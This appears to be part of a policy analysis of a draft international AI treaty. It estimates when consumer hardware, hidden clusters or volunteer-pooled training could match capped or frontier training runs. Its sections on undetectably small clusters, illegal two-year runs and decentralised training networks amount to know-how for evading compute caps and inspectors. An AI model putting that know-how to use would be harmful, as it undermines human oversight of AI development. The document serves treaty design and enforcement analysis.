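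Chip factories ordered during the boom would add to the surplus. Epoch AI estimates that substantially upgrading a factory takes about two years and building an advanced one from scratch takes four to five. A factory begun in 2026 might therefore open in 2030 or 2031, several years into a treaty. Its owner could cancel the project, but would have less reason to once most of the money was spent.

Cheaper memory would mostly give consumers a one-off gain. If the RTX 5090 returned to its list price, a buyer would get 2.5 times as much computing for the same money as in September 2026, but only as much as the list price implied in 2025. Sales could also recover to 44.8 million cards a year, a third more than Peddie forecasts for 2028. Cards might also carry more memory, which already limits how well gaming cards can train large models. Peddie warns that the shortage could lead manufacturers to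 stop increasing it.

### Demand from existing models

The size of the surplus depends on how much AI demand a treaty removes. Under MIRI's draft, companies could keep running existing models in monitored data centres, and running them already accounts for some of the shortage. TrendForce attributes part of the demand for server memory to AI agents, which carry out tasks on general-purpose servers, 蘇 reports. Contract prices rose in the third quarter mainly because North American cloud companies placed extra orders for ordinary server memory, according to Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). If customers kept finding new uses for existing models, memory could stay scarce despite a cap on training.

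Chip orders would probably fall much further than chip use. Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, chips bought in the past year make up 70% of total capacity. If a treaty held capacity constant and chips lasted five years, owners would need to replace only about 20% of it a year, so purchases would fall by about 70%.

The fall would be steeper at first because most of the chips would be new. In this example, owners would replace only 9% of capacity during the first three years, but 70% in the fifth. Chipmakers would have several years of very low sales before replacement orders rose sharply. Growing use of existing models would reduce the slump, as would owners replacing chips early to save electricity.

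### Less money for new generations

At Epoch AI's assumed price of $25,000 per chip, sales of H100s and H200s rose from about $22 billion in 2023 to $67 billion in 2024. Income on this scale helps pay for chip design and justifies investment in new manufacturing technology, much of which gaming cards and phones later share. If a treaty removed most of this income, consumer hardware would improve more slowly, but the slowdown wouldn't be immediate because companies design chips and order equipment years ahead.

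Past progress suggests that the slowdown would be limited. GPU price-performance improved by 33% a year between 2006 and 2021, and for much of that period gamers provided most of Nvidia's revenue, so rapid progress does not require AI revenue. But AI revenue may matter more now because transistors are getting harder to shrink.

Gaming cards would also get fewer features from AI chips. Tensor cores, for example, reached Nvidia's gaming cards a year after its data-centre chips. Nvidia would still have a reason to improve them, because games now use them to sharpen images, but it would have less reason to add features that help only with training, such as faster links between cards.

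Consumer hardware would probably be cheap and plentiful for a few years, then improve more slowly. A forecast that included only the lost revenue would miss the early surplus, which could put more capable machines in private hands just as the treaty began.

### Production limits and research bans

MIRI's draft would also control chips directly. Under Article VI, inspectors would track AI chips from fabrication to installation in a registered facility, and production would stop at any factory they could not monitor. The United States and China, which would initially make up the treaty's Executive Council, could limit the number of AI chips produced each year. Scher and colleagues intend such limits to allow for replacement and "modest expansion", while preventing a country from building up spare capacity before it leaves the treaty.

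A limit on AI chips alone could speed up progress in consumer hardware. A factory that reached its AI quota could fill the rest of its schedule with processors for phones and PCs, which member states could still trade freely. It is less clear whether the factory could also make unlimited gaming cards, because the draft defines AI chips as those designed primarily for AI but lists GPUs as an example. If gaming cards counted, inspectors would have to track about 45 million a year at 2025 sales levels, compared with a few million AI chips.

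Article VIII could have a much larger effect because it restricts research into more powerful or efficient AI chips and into better ways of fabricating "AI-relevant" chips. AI chips and phone processors share some manufacturing processes, so a strict ban on fabrication research would slow nearly all advanced electronics. A narrower ban might cover only steps specific to AI chips, such as stacking their memory. Scher and colleagues also suggest that the treaty might later restrict research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently, if it threatened verification.

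### Could states halt chip progress?

If consumer machines came close to being dangerous, governments could go further and stop chips from improving at all. Hardware improves fairly steadily, so they could foresee this years or decades ahead. They would also need to regulate only a few companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips used for AI, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. Regulating these companies would be far less intrusive than inspecting people's computers.

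A milder treaty would let chips improve but require powerful new ones to run only approved software. Phones and games consoles already restrict software this way, and most of their owners hardly notice. Governments could spend the warning period developing chips that block large training runs without revealing what else the chips' owners do.

A complete halt would deprive hospitals, carmakers and scientists of better chips. It would also hurt chipmakers, whose income depends partly on customers replacing old products with better ones. DRAM makers alone took in more than $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Yicai. They could keep selling current designs, but customers would have less reason to upgrade. A government willing to limit AI data centres might not accept a freeze on the whole electronics industry.

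Only a few manufacturers lead the AI hardware industry, but their large workforces would make enforcement harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that the main AI hardware companies employ about a million people, compared with roughly 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies. They suggest monitoring the hardware companies instead of individual staff. Such monitoring would not cover companies in countries outside the treaty, and China is already developing its own supply chain, so the plan depends on China taking part.

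Software restrictions don't affect unrestricted machines already in use, and they have to withstand tampering by owners with physical access to the chip. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could resist a capable state acting covertly. Replacing the unrestricted machines would take even longer.

Halting hardware progress would not immediately stop computing capacity from growing, since people would still be replacing older machines and prices could keep falling. Governments would therefore have to act several years before consumer hardware became dangerous, when the threat would still look distant and the drawbacks of a halt would already be obvious. A halt is a credible way to lengthen a treaty that already has strong support, but it is much less convincing as an emergency measure.

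### Growth rates under a treaty

The projections below use three rates of improvement in the price-performance of hardware outside the treaty's monitoring. These rates are judgements based on past trends, since no comparable treaty has been in force.

| Case | Growth per year | Doubling time | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6-fold |
| Central | 25% | 3.1 years | 9-fold |
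| High | 40% | 2.1 years | 29-fold |

The low rate of 10% a year assumes that governments enforce a broad ban on fabrication research. Most remaining gains would come from cheaper production and better use of existing technology. The price-performance of AI chips rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, which gives a rough idea of progress without a major new generation. The low rate is higher than 6% to allow for further savings as companies pay off their factories.

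In the central case, chipmakers keep developing consumer products, but with less revenue and some restrictions on research. Spare capacity makes up for part of the loss. Hardware improves more slowly than the historical rate of 33% for all GPUs, and at close to the 26% rate for the best-value cards.

The high rate applies if the treaty restricts only specialised AI chips and manufacturers move their engineers and factories to gaming cards. It matches the 40% growth among GPUs used for machine learning between 2006 and 2021. The 49% recently measured for AI chips would be too high even in this case, because it reflects a change of chip generation driven by spending that a treaty would reduce.

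All three rates start from 2025 prices, before most of the increase caused by the memory shortage. A projection starting from late-2026 prices would need to add a one-time gain, up to 2.5-fold for the top gaming card, if a treaty brought prices back down. If demand for existing AI models kept memory scarce, buyers would continue to get less performance per dollar than projected. The same rates can also describe growth in installed capacity if yearly unit sales and the time people keep their machines stay roughly constant, and if speed per machine grows as fast as price-performance.

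## When one owner's hardware could match a capped run

With $500,000 of hardware bought in 2025, one owner could complete the largest run that MIRI's draft treaty allows, 10^24 FLOP, in two years. The largest run known so far would take the same hardware about 1,000 years. The owner will probably be able to match that run within a few decades if the treaty lets them keep adding faster hardware, but will not if it holds them to a fixed capacity.

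### The matching-date formula

The calculation starts with four choices: the run to match, the time allowed for it, the owner's budget, and the share of their rated speed that the chips achieve in practice. Together these give the gap, which is how many times too slow the owner's hardware is today:

gap = FLOP in the run ÷ (budget × FLOP/s per dollar × share of rated speed × seconds allowed)

If the FLOP/s that a dollar buys grows by a fraction g each year, the owner has to wait

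years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(1 + g)

The wait is the number of doublings needed to close the gap, multiplied by the doubling time. Adding the wait to the starting year gives the matching date, when the owner could buy hardware fast enough for the run. A run allowed one year would finish a year after that date. If the gap is one or less, the owner can already match the run.

By MIRI's figures, sixteen H100s need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, or about 5 × 10^23 FLOP a year. This assumes the chips run at half their rated 8-bit speed, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. At Epoch AI's 2025 price of $26,000 per H100, the chips take up about $416,000 of the $500,000, leaving $84,000 for servers and networking.

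An owner who wanted to finish the 10^24 run in one year instead of two would face a twofold gap in computing power. At the central growth rate of 25% a year, that gap closes in 3.1 years, or around 2028.

The date is fairly insensitive to errors in the gap because it depends on the gap's logarithm. If the chips achieved only a quarter of their rated speed, the gap would double and the date would be one doubling time later, about three years in the central case. The growth rate matters much more. A 1,000-fold gap closes in 21 years at 40% a year but takes 72 years at 10%.

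### If the treaty exempts some types of chip

Under a treaty that covers only named types of chip, the owner could spend the whole budget on exempt hardware, however fast that hardware becomes. The H100 is a convenient benchmark for what that budget buys, but the treaty would cover H100s, so the owner would have to use something else, such as gaming cards.

The largest known training run is Grok 4's, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 is a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. For $500,000 of hardware to match that run in one year, performance per dollar would have to rise 1,000-fold, or almost exactly ten doublings. That would take 21 years at Epoch AI's doubling time of 2.07 years for GPUs used in machine learning, or 25 years at the 2.46-year doubling time for all GPUs. That puts the match between about 2046 and 2050 if hardware progress continued at its past rate,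 and around 2056 at the central rate for progress under a treaty.

The true frontier may be higher, because companies disclose little about their newest models. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computation used to train frontier language models is growing fivefold a year. If that trend has held since Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly ten times as much as Grok 4. This would add another ten years in the central case.

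Errors in the estimates for individual models matter less. When developers publish no training details, Epoch AI often infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose training compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size moves the central matching date by three and a half years.

Postponing the freeze makes it look more durable, because each extra year of fivefold growth raises the frontier enough to push the matching date about seven years later in the central case. But each year's delay also allows a run five times as large, so the later matching date is no reason to wait.

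The table gives the number of years from 2025 until an owner could match each of three training runs by running their hardware for one year. One of the runs is GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which Epoch AI estimates took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The smaller budget, $2,500, is roughly the price of a good gaming PC.

| Run to match | Budget | Gap | Years at 10% growth | Years at 25% | Years at 40% |
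|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap in MIRI's draft (10^24 FLOP) | $500,000 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) | $500,000 | 42 | 39 | 17 | 11 |
| Grok 4 (5 × 10^26) | $500,000 | 1,000 | 72 | 31 | 21 |
| Cap in MIRI's draft | $2,500 | 400 | 63 | 27 | 18 |
| GPT-4 | $2,500 | 8,400 | 95 | 40 | 27 |
| Grok 4 | $2,500 | 200,000 | 128 | 55 | 36 |

These figures use the H100's price per operation, but gaming cards are cheaper per operation. If a $2,500 card has a fifth of an H100's speed, which is within MIRI's range of a tenth to a third, then one H100-equivalent costs $12,500 in gaming cards, compared with $31,250 in MIRI's set. The owner would get 2.5 times as much speed for the same money, which would make every central date about four years earlier. Across MIRI's full range, the owner would get 1.25 to 4 times as much speed, and the dates would be one to six years earlier.

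But a price rise like the one in 2026, when the top gaming card reached about 2.5 times its list price, would cancel this advantage. Slow links between the cards would also cancel it if they cut the share of rated speed the cards achieve from 50% to 20%. Some loss of this kind is likely, because two hundred gaming cards exchange data much less efficiently than sixteen H100s.

Physical limits are a different reason to doubt the longest waits in the table. At an H100's efficiency, a run the size of Grok 4's would use about 98 million kilowatt-hours, even with 8-bit arithmetic and without counting servers or cooling. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the ceiling, 207 times the H100's efficiency, it would still use about 474,000 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $47,000 at ten cents each. An owner with $500,000 could pay this, but it is 19 times the smaller budget.

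Memory is also a problem for the owner of a single card. Developers often train on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would produce a model with 2 trillion parameters. Training usually needs around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 33,000 gigabytes, which is about 1,400 times what a 24-gigabyte card holds. If memory per dollar grew by 11% a year, as it has in data-centre GPUs with similar memory, closing that gap would take 69 years. The owner could train a smaller model on more text or keep moving data to and from slower storage, but either would make the run less effective. A hobbyist is therefore very unlikely to match the pre-freeze frontier alone, whatever the growth rate implies.

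An exemption for gaming cards would fail almost immediately under MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP. A company could legally buy $1 million of exempt hardware in the treaty's first year and use it to finish a training run of that size within another year.

### Why very long runs rarely pay

The table allows one year per run. More patience doesn't bring the dates forward by much, for a reason that Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out for developers with a fixed budget and a deadline. Such a developer can start early on slow hardware or wait for faster hardware and have less time to use it. If the developer buys at time S and must finish by time T, the total computation is proportional to

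e^(gS) × (T − S)

where g is the continuous growth rate, equal to ln 2 divided by the doubling time. Waiting slightly longer raises the speed in proportion to g and shortens the run in proportion to 1 ÷ (T − S). The two effects balance when the run lasts 1 ÷ g years. With a doubling time of 2.46 years, g is 0.281 and the best length is 3.55 years.

Suppose the deadline is ten years away. An owner who starts now gets ten years of computation at today's speed. An owner who waits almost six and a half years can buy hardware about six times as fast and run it for the remaining 3.55 years, which yields more than twice as much computation for the same purchase price.

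The same rule gives the earliest possible finish for a run of a given size. With the 1,000-fold gap and a doubling time of 2.46 years, an owner who allows one year for the run would buy the hardware after 24.5 years and finish after 25.5. An owner who allows 3.55 years would start sooner, on slower hardware, and finish after 23.6 years, which is 1.9 years earlier.

If a treaty slowed hardware progress, there would be less to gain by waiting for better hardware before starting a run, so longer runs would be more worthwhile. The best length rises to 4.5 years at the central rate of 25% and 10.5 years at the low rate of 10%. Longer runs would therefore offset some of the delay from restricting chip research.

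Frontier developers have stronger reasons to keep their runs short, since a run started later could overtake a long one by using better training methods as well as better hardware. With hardware improving 1.35-fold and algorithms 3-fold a year, Epoch AI calculates a maximum run length of 8.6 months (90% interval 6.1 to 14.2). Its estimate assumes that methods keep improving at the pre-treaty rate, which MIRI's draft would try to prevent.

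This limit matters for treaties that restrict the speed of licensed clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that set an absolute ceiling on a cluster's speed. *A Narrow Path* sets it at 10^19 FLOP/s and *Keep the Future Human* at 10^20. Both cap training at 10^27 FLOP. Again assuming 8-bit training at half of peak speed and thresholds stated in 16-bit operations, a cluster at the ceiling would need 3.2 years to reach the cap under *A Narrow Path* and about 116 days under *Keep the Future Human*. While methods were still improving quickly, a developer under *A Narrow Path* would have little reason to attempt the largest run allowed.

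### If the treaty limits capacity

The rule about long runs does not apply to someone who must stay at 16 H100-equivalents. With 8-bit numbers, a run of 10^24 FLOP started in 2050 would still take two years, so someone determined to break the cap has little reason to wait.

Two years is a long time to run a cluster illegally, but the electricity would cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that sixteen H100s draw about 16 kilowatts including their servers, or 26 with cooling. At 26 kilowatts, the cluster would use about 456,000 kilowatt-hours over two years, which would cost about $46,000 at ten cents each.

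Hardware failures would probably not prevent the run either. Sevilla and colleagues cite the logbook for OPT, a language model from Meta. Failures kept Meta's engineers from training it for more than one or two days at a time on 128 servers. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, so if failures are proportional to the number of servers, the owner would face one every two to four months, or six to eleven in two years. An owner who regularly saved the model's parameters could restart each time with little loss.

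Hardware progress increases the number of people who could attempt this. In the central case, a set of 16 H100-equivalents costs about $54,000 after ten years, $5,800 after twenty and $2,500 after twenty-four. The ten-year cost is $17,000 at the high rate and $193,000 at the low rate. Only a well-funded laboratory could buy such a set in 2025, but many small businesses could afford one by the mid-2030s, and hobbyists could by the 2040s. A treaty that relies on owners to obey the cap would then need far more of them to comply.

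One reader of MIRI's proposal objected online that its limit of sixteen chips is needlessly strict. The reader calculated that sixteen chips would take about 2,000 years to match the largest runs of 2025. The reader argued that the treaty could safely allow about 64 H100s, since those runs had caused no catastrophe. Even if better algorithms cut the required computation tenfold, a cluster of that size would need about 50 years to match the frontier.

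The arithmetic is correct for 16-bit numbers, and using 8-bit numbers reduces the 2,000 years to about 1,000. The objection is a sound reply to the claim that small clusters directly threaten the 2025 frontier. But MIRI's cap is 500 times lower than that frontier, to leave a margin for better training methods. With 64 H100s, an owner could reach 10^24 FLOP in six months and the monitoring threshold of 10^22 in less than two days. The cluster limit would then do little to enforce either threshold.

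The objection also holds only if the owner starts from nothing. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers have released many of them openly. An owner could download one and train it further. Sixteen H100s would take 73 days to reach the draft's limit for such training, 10^23 FLOP, and 64 would take 18 days. Whether the hardware limit should be sixteen or 64 H100s therefore depends on what people can do with a modest amount of extra training on an existing model, which the 2,000-year figure doesn't measure.

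A larger, hidden cluster is a more serious threat than a permitted one. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily find 100,000 chips in one place, and probably 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find. The table applies the same assumptions as before, 8-bit training at half the rated speed, to hidden clusters of three sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Cost at MIRI's 2025 price | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for GPT-4's run | Time for Grok 4's run |
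|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $3 million | 4 months | 7 years | 160 years |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 12 days | 8 months | 16 years |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 28 hours | 25 days | 19 months |

A hidden cluster of 100 chips could break MIRI's cap three times a year, so at that size the cap depends on inspectors rather than slow hardware. But matching a frontier model like Grok 4 in a reasonable time would take a cluster large enough that inspectors would probably find it. Falling prices make smaller clusters affordable to more people, and in the central case 1,000 H100-equivalents would cost $500,000 by about 2044.

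### When a single gaming card reaches the limits

Under a capacity rule, hardware progress eventually burdens people with no interest in training AI. Besides limiting clusters to 16 H100-equivalents, MIRI's draft would have member states make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, so that they notice anyone assembling a cluster from loose chips. Ordinary devices could cross that lower threshold as hardware improves.

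A card with a third of an H100's speed has to become 3 times as fast to pass the lower threshold and 48 times as fast to pass the higher one. A card with a tenth of the speed has to become 10 and 160 times as fast. The table gives the resulting dates. The first row uses the trend that Rahman found in machine learning hardware. The others use the central and low rates for a treaty, assuming that buyers keep paying about the same for a card.

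| Growth in speed per card | Passes 1 H100-equivalent | Passes 16 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 36% a year | 2029–2033 | 2038–2042 |
| 25% a year | 2030–2035 | 2042–2048 |
| 10% a year | 2037–2049 | 2066–2078 |

The best gaming cards are at the fast end of MIRI's range, so they would probably cross the first threshold around 2030 unless a treaty severely slowed chip development. Member states would then have to monitor sales of individual gaming cards, starting with the most expensive. If the rule applies to whole purchases, an order of four top cards already exceeds the threshold.

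The second threshold is less certain, because a 48-fold gain may not be possible with present chip technology. Epoch AI's model of GPU limits allows a 2-fold to 20-fold gain over a top card from 2022, without counting tensor cores. Designers would have to get the rest from more specialised circuits or stacked layers. Energy is less of an obstacle. Sixteen H100s draw 11,200 watts, so a 300-watt card would need 37 times their efficiency to match them, well below Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit, which is 207 times.

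Such a card might also be poor at training because it has too little memory. If memory on these cards grew 11% a year from 24 gigabytes, it would not reach the draft's limit of 1,280 gigabytes until the 2060s. The owner would have to register the card for its speed, even though it might have only about a tenth as much memory as the sixteen H100s whose rated speed it matched.

Groups of machines in one place would cross the limit much earlier, since the draft counts chips in the same location as one cluster. A gaming café with 30 PCs would pass the limit of 16 H100-equivalents once each PC's card exceeds 0.53. In the central case, this happens around 2027 for cards at the fast end of MIRI's range and around 2033 for cards at the slow end.

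The treaty's technical body could raise the limit to spare such owners, but every increase shortens the time an illegal run takes. If the limit were 160 H100-equivalents, one owner could reach 10^24 FLOP in 73 days without registering any hardware. If the body kept the limit at 16, it would eventually have to exempt gaming cards by type or monitor the homes of people who had bought one to play games.

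## When pooled hardware could match a capped run

Pooled training would use machines that people already own, without anyone having to buy a cluster. Gaming cards, PCs, phones and consoles have a combined speed of very roughly 30 million H100-equivalents. In theory, less than 1% of that could match Grok 4's training run in 100 days. The share that anyone could assemble is much smaller. In the central estimate below, a worldwide pool of such machines could exceed the cap in MIRI's draft immediately, but could not match Grok 4's run until the mid-2040s.

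Pooling weakens limits on cluster size because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, such limits assume that large runs need large, identifiable data centres.

### The world's computing capacity

AI chips are the best-measured part of the total. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that more than 15 million H100-equivalents had been sold, measured by 8-bit speed. By May, the estimate for the end of 2025 was about 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Probably only 12 to 16 million of these were running, because data centres need time to install the chips they buy. Epoch AI expected capacity to grow two- to threefold in 2026, which would bring the total sold to between 40 and 60 million.

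The uncertainty varies by maker. Epoch AI's 90% range for Nvidia's H100 and H200 sales in the third quarter of 2024 runs from 15% below its central estimate to 18% above. For one of Google's chips in the same quarter, it runs from 40% below to 49% above. The count covers five large chip designers and omits smaller ones.

Consumer hardware has no comparable count. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) wrote that the field still needed a precise estimate of the computing power that could be pooled from consumer GPUs. The consumer figures in the table are therefore assumptions about how many devices are in use and how fast the average one is at 16-bit arithmetic. The table assumes 200 million gaming cards are in use, or about four and a half years of sales at the 2025 rate. It rates each at a tenth of an H100, the bottom of MIRI's range, because many are old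 or were cheap when new.

The Chip Letter's *Deep Thought, Deep Learning and the World's Total Computing Resources* offers rough totals from 2023 for servers and supercomputers. It put the public clouds at 30 million servers, a figure it called a wild guess, with a combined speed of 15 × 10^18 64-bit operations per second. Servers are faster on shorter numbers, so the table assumes each server performs 10 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, totaled 5.2 × 10^18 64-bit operations per second in June 2023, equal to 200,000 H100s at that precision. Larger supercomputers have opened since then, and some of their chips are also in Epoch AI's count.

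| Hardware | Basis of the estimate | Millions of H100-equivalents | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, end of 2025 | Epoch AI's sales estimates | 20 | 12–23 |
| Gaming cards | 200 million at a tenth of an H100 | 20 | 7–50 |
| Phones | 5 billion at 1 trillion FLOP/s | 5 | 1–20 |
| PCs, without gaming cards | 1.3 billion at 2 trillion FLOP/s | 3 | 1–13 |
| Consoles | 100 million at 20 trillion FLOP/s | 2 | 1–4 |
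| General-purpose servers | 30 million at 10 trillion FLOP/s | 0.3 | 0.06–3 |
| TOP500 supercomputers | 2023 total, compared at 64 bits | 0.2 | 0.1–1 |

The total is about 50 million H100-equivalents, of which 30 million is in hardware other than AI chips. The 30 million could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, mostly because of the gaming cards. Servers and supercomputers hardly affect that figure.

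A treaty would register most AI chips, so the rest of this section counts only the 30 million H100-equivalents of other computing hardware. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of AI computing capacity, nearly all of it in large data centres. Five leading AI developers used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to the central estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

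### What the total could do in theory

One million H100-equivalents that achieve 30% of their rated 16-bit speed for 100 days would perform

10^6 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

That is five times the compute used in Grok 4's training run and 2,600 times the cap in MIRI's draft, and it would take 2% of the world's computing capacity. The single-owner estimates assumed 8-bit training at half the rated speed. Under those assumptions, the same chips would provide 3.3 times as much compute.

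At 30%, a run of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days takes about 390 H100-equivalents and a run the size of Grok 4's takes 195,000. The world has far more than either, so the total says little about when a pool could match a capped run. What matters is how much of it would be usable:

usable compute = stock × share available × share with enough memory × efficiency after communication losses

### How many machines people would contribute

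The largest volunteer computing project so far is Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move. It peaked early in the COVID-19 pandemic, with 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million CPUs. Kryś and colleagues calculate that the GPUs supplied about 94% of the computing power, although CPUs outnumbered them 17 to 1. Ordinary PCs and phones would probably add even less to an AI training run, so the computing power of a pooled run would depend mainly on the number of gaming cards.

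If as many people took part today, they would contribute about 0.14% of the world's gaming cards. The central case below rounds this to 0.1%.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) multiplies Folding@home's peak speed, 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, by 100 days and gets about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size of GPT-4's training run. Kryś and colleagues caution against applying this speed to AI, because training is a very different kind of work. Folding@home can give each machine a separate piece of a simulation, whereas machines that train one model have to keep exchanging results. But cards have improved a great deal since 2020. If each card were rated at a tenth of an H100's speed, 280,000 of them would have a combined rated speed 11 times Folding@home's peak.

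People joined Folding@home to help with medical research during an emergency, and joining was legal. Someone organising a banned training run would have to persuade a similar number of people to break the law, and could hardly do so without the authorities hearing about it. The 0.1% figure may therefore be too high for a treaty that governments enforce.

Payment might attract more people than a good cause. Epoch AI's second comparison is with Bitcoin, whose network pays the owners of machines that process its transactions. Epoch AI values the network's equipment and buildings at about $30 billion, enough to build an AI data centre that could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. This compares only budgets, since Bitcoin machines are built for one calculation and cannot train AI models. Under MIRI's draft, nobody could spend $30 billion on AI chips without inspectors noticing. Still, Bitcoin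 shows that paid strangers will run a vast amount of hardware with no central owner, so the high case allows for 1%.

Epoch AI concludes from the two comparisons that the largest pooled networks could grow to 30 to 3,000 times their 2025 size. They could then train models using 50 to 5,000 times as much computation, with longer runs.

### Memory

In the simplest form of pooled training, every participant holds a complete copy of the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 24-gigabyte gaming card can hold a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

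The alternative is to split the model so that each machine holds only some of its layers. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8.6-billion-parameter model trained this way, mostly on consumer GPUs. By the same rule of thumb, that model needs about 138 gigabytes, more than any gaming card has. Splitting spreads the memory requirement across the group but doesn't remove it, so one copy of the 2-trillion-parameter model from a run of Grok 4's size would still fill about 1,400 cards.

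Even when a model is split across machines, each machine needs enough memory for its part, which rules out most phones and many older graphics cards. The central case assumes that 30% of the available capacity has enough memory. That figure is a judgement, and the right one depends on the size of the model.

### The discount for slow connections

In a data centre, chips exchange their corrections to the model after every batch of data, over links thousands of times faster than a home connection. At 60 megabits per second, which Epoch AI takes as a typical home upload speed, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take 5,000 years, almost all of it spent waiting for data to arrive.

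Developers get around this by letting each copy of the model train alone for many batches before combining the copies, and by compressing what the machines send. DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, lets copies train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss in quality, which cuts communication 500-fold. Splitting up a model is also less of a problem for larger models, because the data passing between layers grows in proportion to the model's width, while the arithmetic grows with the square of the width.

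Some loss remains, and waiting time is the easiest part to measure. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which machines computed for 20 minutes and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging results, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. For INTELLECT-1, a smaller run from 2024, the figure was 82.1%.

Those two runs used data-centre chips, and each participant held the whole model. When the model is split between machines, the machines also have to wait for each other within each step. Avraham and colleagues found that their network processed 63% as much text per unit of rated computing power as H100s do in a data centre. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports about 65% for a much larger model on data-centre GPUs in five locations. That figure excludes the pauses for combining copies, which took up 18% of the time. Including them lowers it to about 53%.

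Training copies separately also makes each operation less useful, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. According to Epoch AI, going from one copy to eight is as harmful as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. Extending that pattern to 10,000 copies gives a factor of six. Combined with the 63% speed, this reduces efficiency to about 10%.

The factor of six is extrapolated far beyond any experiment, and it may be too high for large models. The central case implies a pool of 90,000 suitable cards, which could hold only 64 copies of a 2-trillion-parameter model. With 64 copies, the same pattern gives a factor of 2.25 and an efficiency of 28%. But nobody has split a model across 1,400 home computers, as each copy would require, and the losses within each copy could easily exceed the 37% that Avraham and colleagues measured with a small model.

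### Low, central and high cases

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock outside AI chips (H100-equivalents) | 10 million | 30 million | 90 million |
| Share available | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Share with enough memory | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| Efficiency after communication losses | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| Usable compute (H100-equivalents) | 20 | 900 | 324,000 |
| Equivalent data-centre run in 100 days | 5 × 10^22 FLOP | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 8 × 10^26 FLOP |

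The high result is 16,000 times the low one, but this range somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty because all four inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme together. The share of owners who take part accounts for a factor of 100, more than any other input, and is also the input that a treaty can influence most.

The low case is close to what has already happened. Avraham and colleagues' figures imply that their network had a rated speed of about 41 H100-equivalents, or 26 after the loss of speed. The high case needs the equivalent of nine million average gaming cards, about 30 times as many GPUs as Folding@home had. It also needs training methods that lose almost nothing when copies train separately.

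A treaty's cap counts all operations, including those that communication losses make less useful. In the central case, a pool would perform its first 10^24 FLOP in about seven days and would then breach MIRI's draft. It would need about 43 days to produce a model as good as one a data centre could train with 10^24 FLOP.

The next table shows how long each pool would have to wait, from the end of 2025, before it could match a given run by training for one year. It assumes that the same share of owners takes part throughout and that installed capacity grows by 25% a year, the central rate under a treaty.

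| Run to match | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap in MIRI's draft (10^24 FLOP) | 8 years | at once | at once |
| GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) | 21 years | 4 years | at once |
| Grok 4 (5 × 10^26) | 35 years | 18 years | at once |
| Estimated frontier at the end of 2026 (5 × 10^27) | 46 years | 29 years | 2 years |

The central pool matches Grok 4 in about 2044. That date would move to 2038 if hardware improved by 40% a year, and to the late 2060s if it improved by 10% a year. Under the single-owner assumptions, the central date would be 2039. One owner with $500,000 would not match Grok 4 until 2056.

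### The record of pooled training

Actual pooled runs provide a check on these estimates. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousand times less than Grok 4. Pooled runs had grown by a factor of 600,000 since 2020, or about 20-fold a year.

The table lists the main runs since then, with some earlier ones for comparison. The last column applies the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

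| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 |
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 37 billion | 2 × 10^21 |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 8.6 billion | 532 billion | 3 × 10^22 |
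| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 |
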